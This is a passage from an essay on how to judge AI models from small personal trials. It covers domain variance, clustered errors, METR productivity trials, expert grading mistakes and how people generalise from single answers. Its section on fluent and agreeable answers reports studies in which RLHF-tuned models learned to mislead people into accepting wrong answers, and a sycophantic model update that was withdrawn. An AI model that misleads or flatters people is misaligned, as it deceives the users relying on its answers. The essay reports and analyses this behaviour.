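The standard deviation of these five rates is about 15 points. Some of that is noise, because each rate comes from a limited number of tasks. Subtracting the noise leaves a true spread of about 14 points. The standard errors are then as follows.

| Tasks | Assumed spread (25 points) | Opus 4.8's spread (14 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in one domain | 28 points | 21 points |
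| 20 in one domain | 27 points | 18 points |
| 2,000 in one domain | 25 points | 14 points |
| 20, one in each of 20 domains | 11 points | 11 points |
| 2,000, 100 in each of 20 domains | 6 points | 3 points |

With the assumed spread, an unlimited number of tasks from one domain gives as much information about the overall rate as roughly four tasks from four different domains. With Opus 4.8's spread, it gives as much as about 12 tasks from 12 domains. If protein chemistry is a typical domain and the chemist's model varies as much as Opus 4.8 did, her ten questions give about as much information as six from different domains.

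Five domains are too few to estimate a spread precisely. If domain rates follow a bell curve, the data are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 9 to 43 points. The spread also depends on how strictly the benchmark is scored. Under strict scoring, another model on the same benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had domain scores from 10% to 32%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Under loose scoring, its scores ranged from 74% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

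When a model's scores vary little between domains, one domain is a good guide to the rest. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models averaged 0.97 on the questions linked to an operations research analyst's work and 0.84 on those linked to an office technician's. A tester who picked either job would not have been badly misled about the other, though averaging over three models probably smoothed out some of the unevenness. Generalising from one domain can therefore be reasonable, but only if the tester has some reason to think the model does about equally well everywhere, and results from one domain can't show that.

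Performance can also vary within a domain. Customer management is a single line of business, but the sixteen systems on *CRM-Agent-Bench* averaged 90% on onboarding tasks and 56% on customer support. The chemist asked about one family of proteins at one stage of laboratory work. Generalising from those questions to protein chemistry, then to chemistry, then to work in general adds a variance term at each step, and she has a sample of one for each term.

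A specialist can still use such a trial to learn how well a model performs in her own domain, because the between-domain term then drops out. The trial with 2,000 tasks was off by 25 points as a measure of general ability, but it measures the success rate in its own domain to within about one point.

### When the tester picks the domain

The formula assumes a random sample of domains, but people don't choose domains at random. The chemist tested protein chemistry because it is her field. That choice adds bias to her estimate, in addition to the variance, and the average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias.

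Random errors cancel when many people pool their results, but a shared bias remains. Suppose that thousands of users report how Opus 4.8 did in their own domain, and that half of them work in technology while the rest are split evenly among the other four domains in the table. Their reports would average 36%, seven points below the five-domain average of 43%. Another ten thousand reports in the same proportions would not narrow that gap.

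The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Programmers are an obvious example of an over-represented group. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work in 13 groups of industries, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents get far more training on tasks close to coding than on specialised professional work. This could make programmers' reports too flattering, but technology was Opus 4.8's worst domain on *SkillForgeBench*.

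The choice of questions within the domain adds its own bias. People tend to try a new model on problems that they or the previous model couldn't solve, which are harder than their ordinary work. If the chemist did this, even the range of 6% to 51% applies only to her hard questions.

### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists had this argument about words half a century ago. In a typical experiment, each participant reads a few nouns and a few verbs, and the researcher compares the reactions. The researcher treats the participants as a random sample because the finding is supposed to hold for people in general. It is also supposed to hold for nouns in general, but the statistical methods of the time treated the nouns in the experiment as if they were all the nouns there are. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper. A "fixed effect"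 is a factor whose tested values are the only ones of interest, whereas the tested values of a "random effect" represent a wider population.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they were meant to. They also found that Clark's proposed correction was very conservative when the words, or the participants' responses to them, varied little, so it could miss real effects.

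Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same habit in brain scanning. Of 100 randomly chosen experiments, 63 used several pictures, words or other stimuli and called for conclusions that generalised beyond them. They knew of no primary study in their field that had modelled both participants and stimuli as random. In their simulations, the distortion grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. In the worst case, with many participants and few, highly variable stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the strength of the evidence by 81%.

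This carries over almost directly to personal trials, if users take the place of participants and prompts the place of stimuli. If a thousand people ask a model for the same Minecraft clone that Mehta saw all over his feed, they will learn a great deal about that prompt, but even if they all agree, they have evidence about only one task. Westfall and colleagues note that the ordinary analysis becomes correct again in the limiting case where every participant gets a completely different set of stimuli. By the same logic, a thousand users who each tried different tasks from different fields would have real evidence about the model in general.

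One objection to Clark was that researchers don't draw their words at random but match them across conditions for things like length and frequency. Schuurman (2011), summarising later work by Raaijmakers and colleagues, reported that careful matching greatly reduces the bias. The objection is a good one for designed tests, since an evaluator who deliberately balances easy and hard domains can do better than the random-draw formula implies. It doesn't apply to the chemist, who neither drew her domain at random nor balanced it against others.

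Tal Yarkoni, one of the researchers on the brain-scanning paper, widened the complaint in *The generalizability crisis*. He argued that psychologists routinely model differences between people as random but not differences between stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over all of these. Their verbal conclusions then claim far more than their statistics support, and he considered this mismatch central to many of the field's problems, including its trouble with replication. The chemist's conclusion that "the model is weak" likewise claims far more than "two of these ten" can support.

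### Clusters in benchmarks

Benchmarks have the same weakness, because many contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong together. Miller introduced the standard correction, clustered standard errors, to model evaluation. The method takes each pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their scores' deviations from the overall average, and adds up the products. If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

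Accounting for clustering raised an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which translates each of 250 school mathematics problems into several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies so much, analysts have to calculate it for each test.

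The calculation breaks down for a personal trial in one domain, which is a single cluster, because nobody can learn how much domains differ by looking at one. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so with only one cluster the products cancel nearly all of the ordinary variance, and the formula gives a standard error close to zero. The chemist has to take a figure for the spread from somewhere else, as was done with Opus 4.8's in the table above.

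Even with many clusters, the margin of error depends on what the result is meant to describe. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 professional tasks that require reading drawings, charts and scans, 20 from each of ten sectors. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6% on the harder marking criteria, plus or minus 3.6 points. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, because each model attempted each task only once. It is sensible for those ten sectors, but a reader who treats them as a sample of all professional work should add the between-domain term. If the sectors varied as much as Opus 4.8's domains did, the interval would grow to about plus or minus nine points. Opus 4.8's spread may be wrong for these tasks, but the results clearly support a claim about the ten sectors much better than one about work in general.

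### Judging one model or comparing two

Users often only want to know which of two models is better, and a single domain may be less misleading for that purpose. The statistical framework for this is generalizability theory, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traces to work by Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. Researchers use it to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others they consider equally acceptable. They estimate a separate variance for each condition, such as the question, the prompt wording, the marker and the run, rather than a single error term.

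*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as markers, uses this framework to separate two kinds of error. Relative error includes only what changes the order of the things being measured. Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all the scores together. "This model is weak" is an absolute claim. If protein chemistry is hard for every model, a score like the chemist's two out of ten will make any model look weak, but a comparison of two models on the same questions may still be right.

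In *SkillForgeBench*, for example, Opus 4.8 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in all five domains, by between 14 and 31 points, so a tester from any one of them would have picked the better model. The lead had a standard deviation of 8 points across domains, about half that of Opus 4.8's own scores, because both models did worse in broadly the same domains.

Models that perform similarly are harder to rank from one domain. On *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 came first in all four domains, but the runner-up was Claude Opus 5.5 in software engineering, GPT-6 Astra in physical engineering and scientific computing, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in machine learning. The benchmark has only 26 tasks, so some of this variation may be noise.

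Safety rankings can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for five models on four benchmarks in four harnesses. The coefficient is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, so 1 would mean a perfectly dependable ranking. It was low mostly because models that did well on one benchmark did badly on another. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of harnesses would raise it only to about 0.5. With so few models the estimate is very rough (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88), but it does not support using one safety test to rank models in general.

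Whatever the domain, a comparison should use the same questions for both models. Some of the variation in difficulty then cancels out when the user subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller calls this gain "free". Ten questions are still very few. Suppose one model gets eight right and the other gets six of those eight, so they disagree on two questions. If the models were equally good, the first would win both disagreements one time in four, the same chance as getting heads on two coin tosses.

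Some errors never average out, however many questions the user asks. *Hidden Measurement Error* distinguishes questions, prompt wordings and runs, which contribute less error as a user collects more of them, from choices such as the temperature and the scoring method, which stay the same throughout a trial. If the chemist marks too harshly, she will mark the hundredth answer as harshly as the first. Only a trial with another marker or other settings would reveal such effects.

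### Why people miss this

Training in statistics doesn't reliably protect people from reading too much into small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman described a question they had asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. Suppose an experiment on 20 subjects has confirmed your theory with a statistically significant result (*z* = 2.23). What is the chance that a further ten subjects, tested separately, will also give a significant result by a one-tailed test?

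The median answer was 85%, but the chance is slightly under half if the true effect is exactly as large as it looked the first time. Half as many subjects should then give a *z* of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58, which is just below the threshold of 1.645. The respondents expected a small sample to resemble the population far more closely than it does. The chemist makes the same mistake if she expects two right answers again, give or take one, from her next ten questions.

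*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) confirmed the effect in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. Participants overestimated how often short runs of coin tosses would split evenly between heads and tails, and underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to even. Someone with both biases will put too much trust in ten answers she got from a model and too little in a benchmark of several thousand questions.

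Correcting both biases would still not solve the chemist's problem. Every toss of a coin is as informative as the one before, so people who reason perfectly about coins know that 2,000 tosses are enough to judge a coin. If they applied that rule to language models, they would wrongly conclude that 2,000 questions about membrane proteins are enough to judge a model.

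## How well users judge what they saw

A count of two right answers in ten is reliable only if the answers were marked correctly. The chemist marked them herself, and she would also rely on her own judgment if asked whether the model had saved her time. People can be badly wrong about both. The best evidence on time comes from programmers, because METR has timed them at work.

### The developers who felt faster

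*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial. Sixteen developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial covered 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. Developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they were allowed to use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

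The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts, who saw a description of the study but not the results, were further off. Economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The 19% comes from times that the developers themselves reported for each job, so the same people supplied both the measurement and the mistaken belief. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), but judging the effect of AI was harder. A developer does each job only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine the other version. The trial could compare average times because the coin toss produced two similar groups of jobs, but no developer sees those averages while working.

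The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if it were 2%, the developers' belief would be off by 22 percentage points.

The trial is weak evidence of how much today's tools help, because its models are long out of date and its setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and their developers knew a great deal that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developer knew well. Becker and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The more durable result is that experienced people, after many hours with a tool, got the direction of its effect wrong.

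### When developers won't work without AI

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
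| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of any change, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

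Suppose that developer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour job, the experiment finds no saving, even though the coin toss is fair, because the toss can only balance the tasks that people submit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do some tasks without AI. Some were less likely to finish the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

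TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for the missing gains in the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced completion time by 6% over the whole sample and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers presumably withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. It also suggests that they had some idea of where AI would help, even if they exaggerated how much.

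People use a model for the jobs they expect it to do well and then report how those jobs went, so anecdotes about only these jobs will overstate the model's benefit. An experiment that is missing these jobs has the opposite bias.

### Asking people instead

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which produced the median factors of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, avoids the problem of withheld tasks. But nobody timed the respondents, so the survey relies on the kind of judgement that the developers in the first trial got wrong. The median respondent estimated that in March 2025, when that trial was under way, AI was already raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. Both results can be right, because the survey and the trial mostly involved different people doing different work.

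METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence their colleagues had measured, overcorrected for it, or done work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, it believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work but suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

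The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

### Studies that need nobody to give up AI

A newer design avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which all participants had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

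There was only one task, so nobody could withhold one, but the figure may not hold for other work. The figure also comes from comparing two models, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, which came from comparing AI with no AI.

METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic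 redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The study does at least examine what the company produced as well as how productive its employees felt.

### Why felt and measured benefits part

One plausible reason is that people judge time by effort. Some developers in the first trial said working with AI was less tiring, and two easy hours may feel shorter than two hard ones. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were trading speed for ease but found the evidence unclear, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the developers had good reason to like the tool, since many people would accept a somewhat longer job if it were less exhausting, though they should know that it takes longer.

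People may also forget the time they spend checking. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, on top of the time spent writing prompts, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to its code. Watching a model write a long function in seconds is more memorable than reading the function, finding the fault and asking again, which is spread out and feels like ordinary work. Nobody tested whether the developers had forgotten this time, but forgetting it would explain how they recorded their hours accurately and still misjudged the total.

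Some of the checking falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. Still, a developer who gives a colleague twice as much code to review can be right about feeling faster even if the team gains nothing.

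The third reason applies even to people who time their work and remember it accurately. When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, so their overall speed-up depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) separates the speed-up on old tasks, which a person would have done before AI, from the speed-up on new tasks, which she chooses now that she has it. The gain in value should lie between the two if she chooses her tasks well and knows how much AI helps with each.

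METR's example is an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Each document takes an hour. Each pull request took five hours before AI and now takes one. The engineer spends half the day on each kind of work, both before and after AI, and the value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

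| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old day's work | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| New day's work | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The speed-up is 8/4.8, or about 1.7, on the old day's work and 24/8, or 3, on the new day's work. The value of a day rises by a factor of about 2.2, from √(4 × 0.8), or about 1.8, to √(4 × 4), or 4. If the engineer reports being three times as fast, that is true of the work they now do, but they are not producing three times as much value. The gap between the survey's medians for speed and value is roughly what one would expect from people in this position.

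METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from the office, including building a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. Such tasks show the largest speed-ups because they would have taken days by hand, which is also why nobody would have done them without AI.

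How common they are is hard to measure. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. But in a check of eight of one person's pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the person would not otherwise have done. METR therefore treats its estimates as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same warning about its own similar estimates, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

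The transcripts also show that users don't always exaggerate. When several of the staff estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, every answer was lower than the language model's estimate. They may have been cautious because they knew about the first trial, and the language model probably overestimated how long the work would take by hand. Users' estimates are unreliable, but they aren't always wrong in the same direction, so one can't correct them by subtracting 40 points.

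Counting code also doesn't establish how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor near the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa also suspects that people write more code than they need because coding with AI is fun. His best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

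### When experts mark right answers wrong

It seems easier, at least for an expert, to judge whether an answer is correct than to judge how long a job would have taken. But experts are sometimes wrong too, and a good model can expose their mistakes.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each has an answer, usually a number, that is easy to check but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex with web access, solved 49.

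Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. The researchers also found that two of the problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible.

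Some invented numbers show why this matters more as models improve. Let *m* be the chance that the model gets a problem wrong and *k* the chance that the expert does. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, the model is right in this share of their disagreements:

*k*(1 − *m*) / (*m* + *k*(1 − *m*))

Suppose the expert is wrong 6% of the time. If the model is wrong on 80% of problems, it is right in fewer than 2% of the cases where the two disagree, and the expert can trust her own answer. If the model is wrong on only 2% of problems, it is right in about 75% of the disagreements. If the expert learned from older models to treat strange answers as wrong, most of the answers she marks down will then be correct.

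The chemist can't tell from her marks alone which of these situations she is in, because the model's error rate is what she is trying to find out. A specialist would be very unlikely to make eight mistakes in ten questions, so the model probably did get most of the eight disputed answers wrong, but she could have misjudged one or two. Checking would also be harder for her than for the physicists, who could redo a calculation. She might need a week at the bench to settle a dispute about how to keep a protein stable, and she has no particular reason to recheck an answer she has already marked wrong.

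Other errors in *TheoPhysEval* show how a reader can miss a wrong answer. One problem was based on a published paper but specified different starting data, and Claude Opus 5.5 used the paper's data instead. A physicist skimming that solution could find each later step reasonable. The benchmark caught the error because the final number didn't match. In another problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five dimensions to a case with four, the sort of error Chandra and colleagues think an expert would spot. But the problems cover so many specialisms that the researchers doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, which makes even a physics professor close to a lay reader on most of the list.

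### Fluent and agreeable answers

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how well it reads. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

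Training can make wrong answers harder for users to spot. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings, which rewards whatever the raters approve of. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, and compared the model before and after such tuning. The tuned model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. People given an hour would presumably have caught more errors, but few users spend even ten minutes checking an answer in a personal trial.

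Agreement has a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people considered conflicts with others. In one of the experiments, the conflicts were real ones from their own lives. People who got responses that took their side became more convinced that they were right, rated the responses as higher in quality and trusted the model more. The experiments concerned personal advice, where there is often no single correct answer, so they don't show how far agreement sways people on factual questions. The preference for agreement can also affect pooled votes on which model is better, and it helped to produce the overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

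All three experiments used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice, as when Opus 5.5 took starting data from the wrong place. The chemist is fairly likely to notice fluent nonsense about membrane proteins. She would be much less likely to notice it if she broadened her trial with ten questions about contract law and marked the answers herself.

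## Why results in one domain say little about another

The chemist might see no need to test contract law. She would doubt a job applicant's chemistry in general if he got eight of ten questions about membrane proteins wrong, and would assume he could add if he could do calculus. People mostly learn the easy parts of a subject on the way to the hard ones, so a single answer is good evidence about many others.

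This reasoning works fairly well for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores. The chemist is wrong to apply the same reasoning to a model, because its strengths and weaknesses can fall where no person's would.

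### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people update their beliefs about a model's other answers after seeing one, which they call the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and metabolism to tracking who stands where in a football match.

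For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and concentrated on those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT picked the right one about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first question was answered correctly. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways, and the text of the questions is enough to predict much of how they do so.

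Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more than right ones did. On 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average chance of a change of belief of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both numbers are probably too high, because BERT had been trained mostly on pairs chosen to change beliefs, but people's actual answers showed the same pattern. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects what people expect on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer makes them more likely to change their minds. One would judge a person the same way, since someone who can't answer an easy question presumably can't answer a hard one.

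The chemist saw eight failures and two successes, and she probably gave each failure more weight than each success. Barnett and Thiergart would do nearly the opposite when judging what a model can do at its best.

### When the better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues explain how a more capable model can serve people less well. A benchmark has a fixed distribution of questions, *p*(*x*), so a model's score is the sum of *p*(*x*) over the questions it gets right. In ordinary use, people choose which questions to give the model based on what they think it can do. The distribution becomes *h*(*x*|*f*), where *f* is the model, and the model's performance is the sum of *h*(*x*|*f*) over the questions it gets right. If a model improves in a way that misleads people about where it will succeed, its performance in ordinary use can fall while its benchmark score rises.

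In one example, two models can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. No human student would have that mix of abilities, so a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks equal numbers of each kind of question, the second model will get a third of them wrong.

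| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Score on a fixed test | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three kinds |
| Share right in use | 100% | 67% |

The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. For every correct answer from the first model, she gets two correct answers and one wrong one from the second. Switching leaves her worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

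The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model on how well people's beliefs, as BERT estimated them, matched what it got right. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the belief that it will be right, and *α* is the weight on mistakes. The average is then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each *α* corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if she is at least *α*/(1 + *α*) sure of a right answer.

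| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the relaxed user and lowest for the most cautious one, for whom Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest. A likely reason is that people see GPT-4 get more questions right and raise their expectations of it everywhere, including on the questions it will fail.

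But the reversal is small. In the last column *α* is 99, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt, 1 − *b*, on questions the model gets wrong. The numbers imply that people would give those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer, whichever model they were using, and GPT-4 is only a point or two worse than Alpaca. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact order of the models deserves little weight. People who have seen one answer do seem to be poor at spotting the questions that a model will get wrong, and better models had not made this any easier.

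### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

The models in that study are about three years old, and people have had a lot of practice with language models since. A more recent experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), gave people much more than one answer to learn from. Its 240 participants worked in random order on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each task, participants saw ten of the assistant's answers along with the correct ones, and repeatedly estimated how likely its next answer was to be right.

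Participants carried part of their belief about the assistant from one task into the next. If someone's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. A bad first task could therefore lower someone's opinion of the assistant well into the second.

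Biswas and colleagues treat zero carry-over as the rational benchmark because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict. A user who doesn't know whether her model is strong or weak can learn something about that from any task, and how much she should learn depends on how strongly real models' abilities correlate across tasks. The experiment can't measure that correlation because the researchers chose the three accuracy levels themselves.

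*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that support this. People regarded AI agents as a single, unified intelligence even when they had evidence against it. They generally overestimated the agents, but underestimated them if their first experiences exposed weaknesses. The chemist, who began with her hardest specialism, is in the same position as the people who underestimated them.

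### Easy questions that models get wrong

A model can be good at law and bad at chemistry. More surprisingly, it can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one of the same kind. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened. The researchers tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing jobs, wording each task in 15 ways. They also surveyed people to place every item on a scale of expected human difficulty.

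Models got more items wrong as the difficulty for people rose, so human intuition was a useful guide within each kind of task. But they made errors at almost every level of difficulty, even the lowest. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard items, and hardly at all on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", a sum that a user who had seen the longer additions would be unlikely to check. The same model might get it right if the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

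Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used the long reasoning that is now standard. Reasoning did not immediately solve the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, reports that the best reasoning models of the time still failed at simple counting, logic and travel planning when the tasks required many steps. They also failed on famous puzzles that the researchers had altered to make them trivial.

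### Has the unevenness narrowed?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from another Google DeepMind team, is the most recent measurement. It contains 544 prompts that most people can solve in about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four near-copies. The strictest score counts a family only if the model gets all four prompts right on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

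| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right | All 16 right: reasoning and language | All 16 right: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 81.5% | 30.5% |
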